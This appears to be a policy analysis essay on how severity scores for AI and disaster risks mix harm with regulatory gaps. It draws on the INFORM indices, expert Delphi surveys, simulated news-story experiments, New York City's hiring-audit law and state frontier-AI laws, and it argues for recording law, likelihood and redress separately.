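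Some of the overlap comes from the data itself. Several of INFORM's indicators are composites, and the audit warns that these may contain information the index also counts elsewhere. For example, maternal mortality is one of INFORM's measures of access to health care, under coping capacity, and is also part of the Gender Inequality Index, which INFORM counts under vulnerability. If more women die in childbirth, both dimensions get worse.

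The audit also tested how much the results depend on INFORM's choices. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recalculated the index 5,000 times, changing the weights by up to 25% in either direction and trying other ways to fill in missing data and combine scores. Only 17 of the 191 countries usually ended up in a different risk class. This is good evidence that the exact weights matter little, but weak evidence against double counting, because moving weight between two dimensions changes few results if they rank countries in much the same order. The test also kept the weight of coping capacity between 25% and 41%, so it doesn't show what the index would look like without it.

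### Four indices and past losses

Different research teams agree more about which countries have weak institutions than about which are exposed to hazards. *Global patterns of disaster and climate risk* (Garschagen, Doshi and colleagues, 2021) compares INFORM with the WorldRiskIndex, the University of Notre Dame's ND-GAIN index of climate vulnerability and readiness, and the Climate Risk Index, which uses deaths and economic losses from past disasters. The first three score the parts of risk separately, so the paper could compare them part by part.

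| Part of risk | Correlations between pairs of indices |
|---|---|
| Exposure to natural hazards | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Vulnerability | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Lack of coping capacity | 0.92 for every pair |

The indices agree weakly on exposure partly because they define it differently. ND-GAIN uses the projected effects of climate change, while the other two count people exposed to hazards such as earthquakes and floods. Their strong agreement on coping capacity is more surprising, because they share few indicators for it. Garschagen and colleagues suggest that the indicators are correlated. Countries with few doctors also tend to have poor telephone networks and more corruption, so teams that choose different indicators get similar rankings.

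The capacity scores may be reliable measures of something broader than capacity. INFORM's score for lack of coping capacity has a correlation of 0.92 with the WorldRiskIndex's score for the same thing, and also 0.92 with the WorldRiskIndex's score for susceptibility, which covers poverty and nutrition, among other things. If the capacity scores measured a distinct ability to cope, we would expect INFORM's to correlate more strongly with the other capacity score than with susceptibility. Both capacity scores may largely reflect how rich and developed a country is.

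The comparison with past losses comes closest to testing whether capacity scores measure something different from harm. The Climate Risk Index, which measures those losses, has correlations between −0.04 and 0.04 with the three measures of coping capacity. Correlations this weak suggest that the capacity scores don't count the same harm twice. They could equally suggest that weak institutions don't increase losses, which would be a problem for the view that capacity is part of risk.

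The data don't firmly support either conclusion. The Climate Risk Index combines deaths with economic losses, and poor countries tend to suffer more deaths while rich ones lose more property. Weak capacity could therefore raise deaths but coincide with low economic losses, so the combined score would show no relationship with capacity. Poor countries also report some disasters less completely, and twenty years of data may miss rare catastrophes. Comparing only deaths, among people who faced similar storms, would be much more informative.

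### Governance in 172 humanitarian crises

Lopez, Nika and colleagues (2023) ran a different kind of statistical test on the INFORM Severity Index, which includes rule of law and corruption in a crisis's severity. In *Can severity of a humanitarian crisis be quantified?*, they applied factor analysis to 172 crises from an early version of the index. This method looks for groups of indicators that rise and fall together and treats each group as the sign of a hidden common factor.

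They began with 35 indicators and ended with 11, in three groups:

- **Governance:** rule of law, democracy, political freedom, gender inequality and respect for civil rights.
- **Access and safety:** people recently killed in the area, restrictions on aid workers' movement, and obstacles to reaching aid.
- **Impact:** the shares of the country's land and people in the affected area, and the share of people affected.

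Lopez and colleagues then added an overall factor behind all three, which they called crisis severity. Governance had the strongest link to it, at 0.73, followed by access and safety at 0.56.

The separate groups are evidence that governance indicators measure something different from the reach of a crisis. This weakens both the objection that the index counts the same numbers twice and the case for calling governance a measure of harm, since a country's rule of law can be poor whether a flood there affects a thousand people or a million.

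The figure of 0.73 supports including governance in severity less strongly than it appears to, because nothing in the model measures severity independently. The overall factor is whatever the three groups have in common. Lopez and colleagues chose its name, and "state fragility" would fit the same numbers equally well. They acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of crisis severity to check the result against, and they found that governance was important only when the model also included facts about the crisis itself.

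The model largely leaves out the most direct evidence about victims. Lopez and colleagues dropped the numbers of people ill, injured and killed in each crisis because too many values were missing. They also dropped the rating of how bad conditions were for the people affected, because it had no clear link to any of the factors. When they put data on people's needs back in, the severity scores were similar. They conclude that conditions are worse in fragile states where aid workers have limited access. This is plausible, but a model without most of the data on hunger, illness and injury cannot establish it.

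The selection of crises may also affect the result. ACAPS considers a country's INFORM Risk score when it decides whether to add a crisis to the index. Transparency International's corruption index contributes to both the risk score and the severity score. A factor analysis of crises chosen this way will include few that well-governed countries handled alone, and adding those crises could change the correlations considerably.

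### What correlations cannot settle

A high correlation between two factors doesn't prove that an index with both is double counting. Poor countries often have weak governments, but poverty and weak government can each make a disaster worse. A family with no savings is in more danger than a rich one even if both can call the same ambulance, and a good ambulance service helps both. An index that left out one of the two factors because they are correlated would miss a cause of harm.

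A low correlation between losses and regulation doesn't rule out double counting either. Suppose fraud losses across countries depend mostly on how much money people have in the bank, and rich and poor countries are equally likely to have a refund rule. Losses and refund rules would then show almost no correlation. But every country's net losses would still reflect whether its banks had refunded victims, so a rater who added points for a missing refund rule would count the unpaid refunds twice.

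Researchers need to know how the figures in a score were produced to tell whether it counts a regulatory gap twice. To measure how much harm the gap causes, they need to compare similar victims with and without the rule, for example by tracking losses in places that adopt a refund duty at different times. Correlations between national scores cannot replace either kind of evidence.

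## What happens to severity ratings when people are told that safeguards exist

Even a well-designed severity score can mislead if raters consider safeguards when asked only about the harm. Someone who reads that Country B has no refund rule might rate a $10,000 fraud there as worse than the same fraud in Country A, which has such a rule, even when told to consider only the victim's loss. If most raters do this, severity ratings will still reflect regulation when the two are recorded in separate columns.

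In studies, both experts and members of the public rated AI harms as less severe with safeguards than without them. But the safeguards also changed what happened to the victims, or how likely it was, so neither group's ratings show that people judge the same injury to be less bad when a law exists.

### Expert forecasts with and without mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

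The severity scale has five levels, with examples, or anchors, for ten areas of harm. Three of the areas are in the table.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Mostly or partly reversible |
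| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Long-term effects, up to severe damage to an ecosystem |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, or irreversible damage to habitats |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Devastation of a continent, or global collapse |

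None of the anchors mentions AI regulation or the lack of it. The environmental anchors do mention whether damage is reversible, so the scale includes irreversibility, but not law, in the severity of environmental harm.

Law can still affect the severity level indirectly. On this scale, a year of voice-cloning fraud in Country B is substantial, with losses of $10 million. In Country A, victims lose $2 million, which is also substantial, but refunds reduce the loss to $200,000, which is minor. The scale refers to "direct" financial loss and doesn't specify whether to subtract refunds.

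For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. An expert's answers for one risk might look like this:

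| Level | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 5% | 10% |
| 2 Minor | 15% | 25% |
| 3 Substantial | 35% | 35% |
| 4 Severe | 30% | 22% |
| 5 Catastrophic | 15% | 8% |
| Mean severity | 3.35 | 2.93 |

Mean severity is the average level, weighted by these probabilities. It falls by 0.42 in the example. In the study itself, it fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe also fell, and the largest drops included these three:

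| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" means the same thing in both scenarios. An expert who moves seven points away from that level thinks a million deaths are less likely, not that they would be less terrible. The summary's statement that mitigations "would reduce the severity of AI harms" is correct in that the experts expected milder outcomes. If a safeguard confines a cyberattack to one city, fewer people suffer. But a reader could easily take it to mean that a given attack is less severe where safeguards exist, and nobody asked the experts about that.

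Some of the experts' comments suggest they treated the levels as fixed. One expert assigned zero probability to minor harm in both scenarios because chatbots had already been involved in suicides, and a death rules out that level.

### Vague scenarios and other limits

The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would sway the experts without meaning much to them. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies, and the comments show that some did. One expert on dangerous capabilities assumed controls on computing power and mandatory tests before release. Another, rating security flaws, listed signed software and practice drills, which a company could adopt without any law. So the fall in mean severity can't be attributed to regulation alone.

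The sizes of the falls are also hard to compare. A risk with a 21% chance of catastrophe has more room to fall than one with a 7% chance, which the researchers call headroom. They add that experts may have thought the gravest risks were easier to reduce, or that work on them had already begun, and the study can't separate these explanations. Comparing proportional falls helps a little. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, but this was a fall of about 44% for the first and 58% for the second.

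The same experts rated both scenarios, so they could tell which one was supposed to be better. One of them wondered how much of the shift came from a bias towards round numbers such as 5 or 10 points. Mean severity fell by similar amounts for risks as different as toxic content and autonomous weapons, which would be expected if many experts took roughly the same amount off every rating. But averaging over dozens of people would also make the falls look more alike.

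Missing regulation is also one of the 24 risks in the study. The researchers call it "governance failure" and define it as inadequate regulation and oversight. One expert gave it a 40% chance of catastrophe under business as usual because it directly causes other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Adding its rating to the rating for weapons would count some of the same attacks twice.

A simpler design holds the harm constant and has people estimate only its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how it would change with various AI capabilities and safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports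 that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Because both estimates concern the same harm, the fivefold increase is clearly in its probability rather than its severity.

### A labelling law in fictional news stories

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, asked members of the public to rate severity directly. They had GPT-4, a language model, write short stories about harms from AI in the news, set in the United States in 2029. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if a law were in force, using the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose requirements include labels on deepfakes and some AI-written articles. This produced 117 pairs of stories.

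The 234 raters, all US residents, each read three pairs. Half of the readings began with the original story and half with the rewritten one. After each story, the rater answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Severity:** how bad, serious, unpleasant or harsh the scenario was.
- **Plausibility:** how reasonable it was to conclude that it might happen.
- **Magnitude:** how many people the harm could affect.
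- **Vulnerable groups:** how specific the risk was to people at greater risk of poor physical and social health.

Barnett and colleagues gave no examples of what a 2 or a 4 meant, because they wanted people's everyday understanding of the words.

Average severity ratings fell from 3.66 to 3.27 when people were told about the law, and magnitude ratings fell from 3.79 to 3.56. Plausibility ratings hardly changed. The table shows the results by theme.

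| Theme | Severity without the law | Severity with the law | Change in severity | Change in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | 3.78 | 2.89 | −0.89 | 0.00 |
| Autonomy | 3.78 | 3.06 | −0.72 | −0.17 |
| Labour | 3.83 | 3.20 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Politics | 4.08 | 3.53 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Well-being | 3.94 | 3.50 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.44 | 3.09 | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| Media quality | 3.59 | 3.25 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
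| Security | 3.67 | 3.56 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Social cohesion | 3.33 | 3.28 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Education | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The falls in severity were statistically significant for the first seven themes but not for security, social cohesion or education. The security result makes sense, because a label does little to stop a hacker. The falls in magnitude were significant only for labour, trustworthiness and media quality.

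In the stories on legal rights, which were all about copyright, severity ratings fell by almost a point while magnitude ratings stayed the same. This is modest evidence that people can judge two aspects of a harm separately instead of lowering every score when a story mentions a law.

GPT-4 changed the events of the stories as well as the law, so the results don't clearly support the view that a missing law makes a harm more severe. In one original story, an AI system invents a political scandal and the candidate drops out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article has an "AI-generated" tag, and readers pay attention to a fact-check that exposes the errors. In another original story, a reader called Mary feels trapped among partisan articles. With the law, labels prompt her to look for opposing arguments by human authors, and she ends up in charge of her own opinions. The average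 severity rating for Mary's story was 4.67 without the law and two points lower with it.

Someone who thinks severity describes only the harm would expect both ratings to fall, because Mary and the candidate are better off in the rewritten stories. The size of each fall also depends on what GPT-4 predicted the law would achieve. Barnett and colleagues told it not to resolve the harm, but it seems to have done so in Mary's story. If GPT-4 had written that everyone ignored the labels, the ratings would probably have fallen less. That dependence matters less for the study's purpose, which was to help policymakers explore what a law might do before they pay for a more rigorous test.

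### A language model in place of the raters

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method to many policies at once. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. People could not rate a rewritten story for each combination, so the study used a language model to predict the ratings they would give. Even then, the computer search could try only a small share of the combinations.

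The search scored each combination partly by how much it reduced harm, after putting severity and magnitude on a common scale:

harm reduction = 0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in magnitude

Barnett and colleagues count a fall in severity almost twice as much as an equal fall in magnitude, because earlier work gives severity more importance. In Country B, these weights could favour a refund rule, which leaves each victim better off, over a takedown rule, which reduces the number of victims. Barnett and colleagues invite policy analysts to choose their own weights.

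In a test of the model, its ratings of 18 stories correlated with those of 109 people at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. These are good results for average ratings, but individuals disagreed widely. The reliability of the 2024 ratings averaged only 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

A model can also match human ratings for the wrong reason. A model that lowered its severity rating whenever a story mentioned a law would still agree with people as long as the stories with laws also had milder events, as many of them did. But it would rate a harm too low if the story mentioned a law that everyone ignored.

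When the search considered only harm reduction, it chose 11 measures on average, and predicted severity fell by 1.76 points. When cost and public support had equal weight with harm reduction, it usually chose one measure, and predicted severity still fell by 1.28. Human raters had reported an average fall of 0.38 for the labelling law. The harms and policies were different, but selection probably explains some of the gap, because a search for the highest scores tends to pick measures whose effects the model overestimates. Barnett and colleagues stress that the model predicts perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones.

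### Experiments that vary only the safeguards

An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of safeguards, because all groups read about the same AI system. AI researchers imagined that they worked for a company and had come to believe its largest model had subjective experience. One group read that there were safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, another read that there were none, and a third read nothing about safeguards. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 to 2.

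| Information about safeguards | Average support | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards exist | 0.54 | 18% |
| None given | 0.52 | 20% |
| No safeguards exist | −0.60 | 56% |

The group that read nothing about safeguards answered almost exactly like the group that read that safeguards exist. Perhaps people assume that somebody has taken precautions unless they hear otherwise. If so, a severity survey that doesn't mention the law may get answers that assume effective laws exist. Alternatively, people may simply read "no safeguards" as a warning.

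The experiment didn't measure severity, however. Suffering was more likely when there were no safeguards, so a researcher could reasonably withdraw support without thinking the suffering itself would be worse.

Another survey, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), randomly varied the features of proposed AI laws, such as whether they were national or international. Participants chose between two proposals and rated their support for each, but they were not asked how bad an injury was.

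### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have kept an injury identical, varied only the law, and asked for separate ratings of severity, likelihood and urgency. A simple version could use a single case of voice-cloning fraud. Every participant would read about the same victim, who lost $10,000 a year ago, in one of four versions:

| | The bank repaid $9,000 within a week | The bank repaid nothing |
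|---|---|---|
| **Law requires refunds** | The bank obeyed the law | The bank broke the law |
| **No such law** | The bank paid voluntarily | The bank had no duty to pay |

The text would have to state that the victim will never recover any more money. Otherwise, participants might assume that a victim with a legal right to a refund would eventually get one.

The experiment needs all four versions, with and without a law and with and without a refund, because laws and refunds usually go together. A participant who rates only the initial loss should give the same severity in every version. One who rates the remaining loss should give a lower severity if the bank paid, with or without a law. If the bank paid the same amount either way, only someone who counts the missing law itself would give a higher severity without a law.

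Each participant would see one version, so they couldn't guess the purpose by comparing two. They would rate how bad the fraud was for this victim, how likely it is that another resident will lose money the same way next year, and how urgently the government should act. The law could reasonably affect the last two answers.

A second set of participants should get only the severity question. People who worry about future victims but have nowhere else to record that worry may give a higher severity rating. If the law affected severity ratings only in this group, an agency could solve the problem by adding questions about likelihood and urgency.

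Paying participants for the experiment would cost only about $2,800 at the $3 per rater that Barnett and colleagues paid in 2026. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect of the law would take roughly 460 people who read about a law and 460 who read that there was none. This assumes that severity ratings vary as much as they did in the 2024 study, where the standard deviation was about 1.1 points.

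An even stricter test would describe a death, because no law can undo one. If participants still rated the death as more severe in a country without a relevant law, the victim's chances of recovery couldn't explain the difference. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with the officials and experts who produce real severity scores. Their training may help them ignore the law, or their experience may make them more likely to consider it.

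Researchers could get a first hint from existing data by sorting all 117 of the 2024 pairs by how much the events change, then checking whether severity ratings still fall when the events hardly change. In one pair, for example, a journalist notices that an AI news service is reporting a thriving job market while her brother can't find work. The law adds a label to the article but changes little else.

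## What each choice does to AI oversight

Governments use severity scores to help decide which laws to pass, enforce and repeal. If the score depends on the law, those decisions change the score as well as the harm, and one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose employers in a city use AI software to screen 200,000 job applications a year, and it wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified people because of their race or sex. Each of them spends an extra six weeks out of work and loses $6,000 in pay. The city council passes a law that requires employers to test the software for bias every year and stop using any tool that fails. For the first year nobody enforces the law, and employers ignore it. Then the city hires inspectors, and wrong rejections fall to 300 a year. A later council repeals the law. Employers keep using the tools they have tested, but as they replace these with untested ones, wrong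 rejections climb back towards 1,000.

In the table, severity and likelihood run from 1 to 5. Lack of response capacity runs from 0 to 10 and depends on whether inspectors can, in practice, make an employer stop using a biased tool.

| | No law | Law passed but not enforced | Enforced law | Just after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300, but rising |
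| Severity, if it describes the harm alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood, rated separately | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2, but rising |
| Lack of response capacity, as a separate factor | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Severity, with a point added if there is no law | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Action, if the gap only triggers one | Consider a law | Pay for enforcement | Keep checking | Consider restoring the law |

The added point disappears as soon as the law exists, like the fraud agency's extra points for harms that no law addresses. The score doesn't change again when inspectors start work, though that is the step that helps applicants. The council therefore gets all the credit for passing the law and none for enforcing it, which costs more. Software companies would also have a reason to support a law that nobody will enforce, because it would lower their product's rating.

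The added point has one advantage, which is that it returns on the day of the repeal, before anyone else loses a job offer. An agency that relied on last year's count of rejections would get no warning. The separate capacity score gives the same warning without treating the unenforced law as if it worked. A rater could also keep the added point until somebody enforces the law, which would give severity ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 4. Passing a law without enforcing it would then no longer lower the rating, but evidence of enforcement is much harder to get than a copy of the law.

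### Laws with little or no effect

New York City shows how hard AI oversight can be. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission and publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this as the world's first such law for commercial products. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective".

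*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which a rater could misread as a sign that the law was working. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, staff sent only three of them to the right place, and rejected applicants may not know that software was involved.

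Even a careful outsider may be unable to tell who is obeying the law. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. It could not conclude that the other 373 had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it applies to their tools.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, but legislators postponed it until 30 June 2026. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it after the AI company xAI sued, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, so the original law never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A rater who lowered a severity score when the law passed and raised it again when it was replaced would have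 recorded two years of improvement that never happened.

A single point for "no law" would also be hard to apply to the replacement for Colorado's AI Act. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Someone would have to decide whether that counts as a law, half a law or no law.

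### Neglected harms and well-regulated ones

A severity score that ignores law has a different weakness. A harm that nobody is dealing with can get the same rating as one that a large agency supervises, and nothing in the list would draw a legislator's attention to the neglected one.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked for such neglect. They took the sector vulnerability ratings from the survey of 272 experts and compared them with 684 federal documents on AI from 2020 to January 2026. Finance and health care got less coverage than public administration or national security, although experts rated both as highly vulnerable. For each risk in each sector, one of their measures is:

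divergence = vulnerability − √(share × depth)

Share is the proportion of the documents on a risk that mention the sector, and depth reflects how many of those describe governance measures in detail. Suppose experts rate health care's vulnerability to privacy breaches at 4 out of 5, which becomes 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the share is 0.25 and the depth is 0.36, coverage is 0.30 and the divergence is 0.45.

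The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws. If members of Congress introduced enough bills to raise the share to 0.49, the divergence would fall to 0.33 even if none passed. The documents also leave out most general laws, many of which apply to American banks and hospitals. Hung and colleagues say they measure attention, not protection, so a high score is a reason to investigate a sector rather than evidence that nobody regulates it.

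The opposite mistake is to relax a rule because it works. When the city enforces its hiring law, likelihood times severity falls from 12 to 6. A council member who sees only the 6 may decide that biased software is a minor problem and vote for repeal. In a 2013 dissent on voting rights, US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg compared this kind of reasoning to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

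The agency could prevent this by publishing both figures, 6 with the law and 12 without it, but the second is only a forecast. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises risk-based regulation for assuming that rules do not fundamentally change how a system behaves. Some software companies might keep their improved products after repeal, and wrong rejections would then stay below 1,000. Others might already have redesigned their tools to fall outside the law, so repeal would not affect them. A range, such as 8 to 12, would better reflect this uncertainty.

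### One model in several jurisdictions

A hiring law covers one city, but a frontier AI model can be available almost everywhere. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for developers of these models focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most other states have no such law.

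Suppose a criminal uses a Californian company's model to shut down hospital computers in New York and in a state without a frontier AI law, and 60 patients in each state suffer the same serious injuries. It would be strange to call the injuries in one state worse. Lawmakers who have passed frontier AI laws don't seem to think severity depends on place either. New York and California set the same threshold for catastrophic risk, although their reporting deadlines differ.

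A rater who counts the absence of a law towards severity also has to decide whose law matters. California's law applies to the developer, and any safeguards the company adds to its hosted model in response will protect patients in every state, so the patients in the state without a law still have some protection. Their own state's law matters more for what happens after they are harmed, such as whether they can sue. If the developer had released the model's weights publicly for download, it could not monitor the copies, and California's law would protect people elsewhere less.

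The attack should therefore have one severity rating for a given injury and a separate entry for each place's laws. Likelihood may also need separate entries, because hospitals in one state may have better backups than those in another. If severity included the gap in regulation, the agency would need a different severity rating for every combination of developer, attacker and victim.

### Keeping the ratings current

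Someone has to update the entries on law, which takes a lot of reading. In the United States alone, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or nearly three a week, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

The rules for a developer can also change without a new state law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois each let a state agency decide that a federal standard is at least roughly equivalent to certain state requirements. A developer can then file a declaration and follow the federal standard instead. This covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and independent audits. Two developers in the same state could therefore be under different rules, and a rater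 who read only the state's statutes wouldn't know.

If severity ratings add points for missing state regulation, Congress could change dozens of them in a day, before anyone suffered an additional injury. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If it had become law, it could have raised any such rating. Later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

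AI models can help read governance documents. Hung and colleagues drew on a project that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 1,000 of them by the risks and sectors they covered. But a model that reads statutes would have missed the problems in New York City, which auditors found by rechecking companies and phoning the city.

State regulators are better placed to check enforcement, though the public may see little of what they learn. Incident reports under New York's new law are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A state with no frontier AI law could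 then at least learn about dangers that developers reported elsewhere.

The work is easier to divide if law has its own field. Lawyers can update that field when a legislature acts, and the people who measure injuries need to revise their figures only when they have new data.

### The case for one number and the case for several

The best argument for a single number is that busy officials act on headlines. A minister with 40 problems and an hour to discuss them needs a ranking. If the agency publishes five columns and no total, a newspaper will probably rank the problems by whichever column looks most alarming, or an official will combine the columns privately. An agency that calculates the total itself can at least publish the weights it used.

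How much a total helps also depends on what the regulator is trying to do. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) distinguishes four models of risk regulation. One allocates a regulator's resources according to risk, and a total suits it well because an agency has to decide where to send its inspectors. Another uses risk assessments for democratic oversight. American environmental law, for example, requires a published assessment before certain projects begin, so that the public can debate them. A single number is nearly useless for that purpose, because people can't debate a score unless they know what went into it.

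Separate fields are more useful when someone has to choose a remedy. If the software makes many mistakes, the city could require tests before employers use it. If each mistake delays an applicant by six weeks, a fast appeal might reduce the delay to one. A law without inspectors needs funding to hire them, and victims without redress need compensation or a way to bring a claim. All four problems could produce the same total. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly links risks to remedies. For risks to critical systems, it lists capacities such as independent verification, anomaly detection and emergency response. For effects on society, it lists public participation and clear boundaries of responsibility.

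An agency can still give the minister a ranking if it calls the total "priority" instead of "severity" and publishes the fields next to it.

### A scale for governance gaps

Meng (2026), in *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres*, scores governance gaps without rating the harm at all. The method, Graph-GAP, takes the ten requirements in guidance on AI and children by UNICEF, the UN's agency for children. It rates each from 1 for a very small gap to 5 for an enormous one, on four questions:

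- **Evidence:** how well the text and outside cases support the requirement.
- **Mechanism:** how clearly the guidance explains the path from a risk to a harm and to a control.
- **Governance:** how far responsibilities, procedures and remedies are in place. A 4 means that oversight and redress are lacking, and a 5 means virtually no arrangements.
- **Indicators:** whether an auditor could measure compliance.

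The GapScore is the average of the four. Non-discrimination, for instance, scored 3.52, 4.30, 4.87 and 4.83, which gives 4.38. Meng also rates readiness, meaning how easily somebody could put the requirement into practice, and combines the two:

priority = GapScore × (1 − readiness / 5)

| Requirement | GapScore | Readiness | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 3.66 | 3 | 1.46 |
| Non-discrimination | 4.38 | 1 | 3.50 |
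| Transparency and accountability | 4.50 | 3 | 1.80 |

Graph-GAP keeps gaps separate from severity, which works well in principle. Child safety has the smallest gap of the ten requirements, but that doesn't mean danger to children is milder than a lack of transparency. Readers have less reason to make that inference because Graph-GAP has no severity score.

The published results are less reliable. Meng's scoring guide gives a readiness of 1 to requirements that existing tools can meet and 5 to those that are currently unfeasible, but in the results Meng treats requirements with higher scores as easier to meet. The formula therefore puts either the easiest or the hardest requirements first, depending on which definition the reader uses. Meng also sorts the requirements into three priority groups by their scores. Non-discrimination has a readiness of 1, but it is in the group to act on without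 delay, which requires at least 3. Privacy has a gap of 4.15, but it is in a maintenance group for gaps below 3. Only two of the ten requirements are in the group where Meng's thresholds would put them.

The ranking also depends on the weights. When Meng replaced the four equal weights with random ones 5,000 times, an average of about 78% of the pairs of requirements kept their order. Three computer programs agreed almost perfectly on the ratings, but they applied the same kind of rules with stricter or looser thresholds, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are right. All of them rated sentences in UNICEF's guidance. Nobody checked what happens in children's centres, which could have excellent complaint procedures that the guidance never mentions.

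### Value judgements inside technical scores

Kaminski objects more broadly that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones, a problem the legal scholar Wendy Wagner named the "science charade". For example, when American regulators were deciding how much of a cancer-causing chemical to allow in food, they used a factor of 100 to convert results from animals to humans. They had chosen this scientific-looking number largely by intuition.

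Adding a point for missing law is the same kind of choice. No experiment could show that a missing law is worth one point rather than half a point or three. A council that disagreed about whether to regulate hiring software could end up arguing about the scoring formula instead, and most residents would be unable to follow that debate.

An average error rate can hide differences between groups. The city's software wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 200. If 800 of the 1,000 victims belong to a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants, the software wrongly rejects 1 in 25 minority applicants but only 1 in 900 of everyone else. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that the way risk-based AI policies construct and calculate risks reproduces existing inequalities. A likelihood rating based on all 200,000 applications would do so here. Kaminski adds that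 risk regulation favours harms that are easy to measure. For example, lost pay is counted in dollars, but the humiliation of repeated rejection usually isn't.

Using separate fields addresses part of this criticism. An agency still makes a value judgement when it decides which harms to list or what counts as a high priority, but readers can find that judgement and dispute it. Officials who rely on instinct instead of scores make such judgements too, and they leave less of a record. Kaminski also notes that risk regulation often fails to compensate injured people, which is a good reason to record redress separately from prevention.

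Kaminski also objects that risk regulators usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. This objection is harder to answer because a scoring form has no obvious place for that question. The agency therefore has to include a ban among the options it considers when it sets a priority.

### A record for one harm

The record below describes the hiring software at the end of the year in which the city had a law but no inspectors.

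| Field | Entry | When to update it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A qualified applicant loses $6,000 in pay on average; severity 3 out of 5; distress not measured | When a new survey of victims changes the figure |
| Likelihood | 1 in 200 applications overall; 1 in 25 for the minority most affected | Each year, after a check of a sample of rejections |
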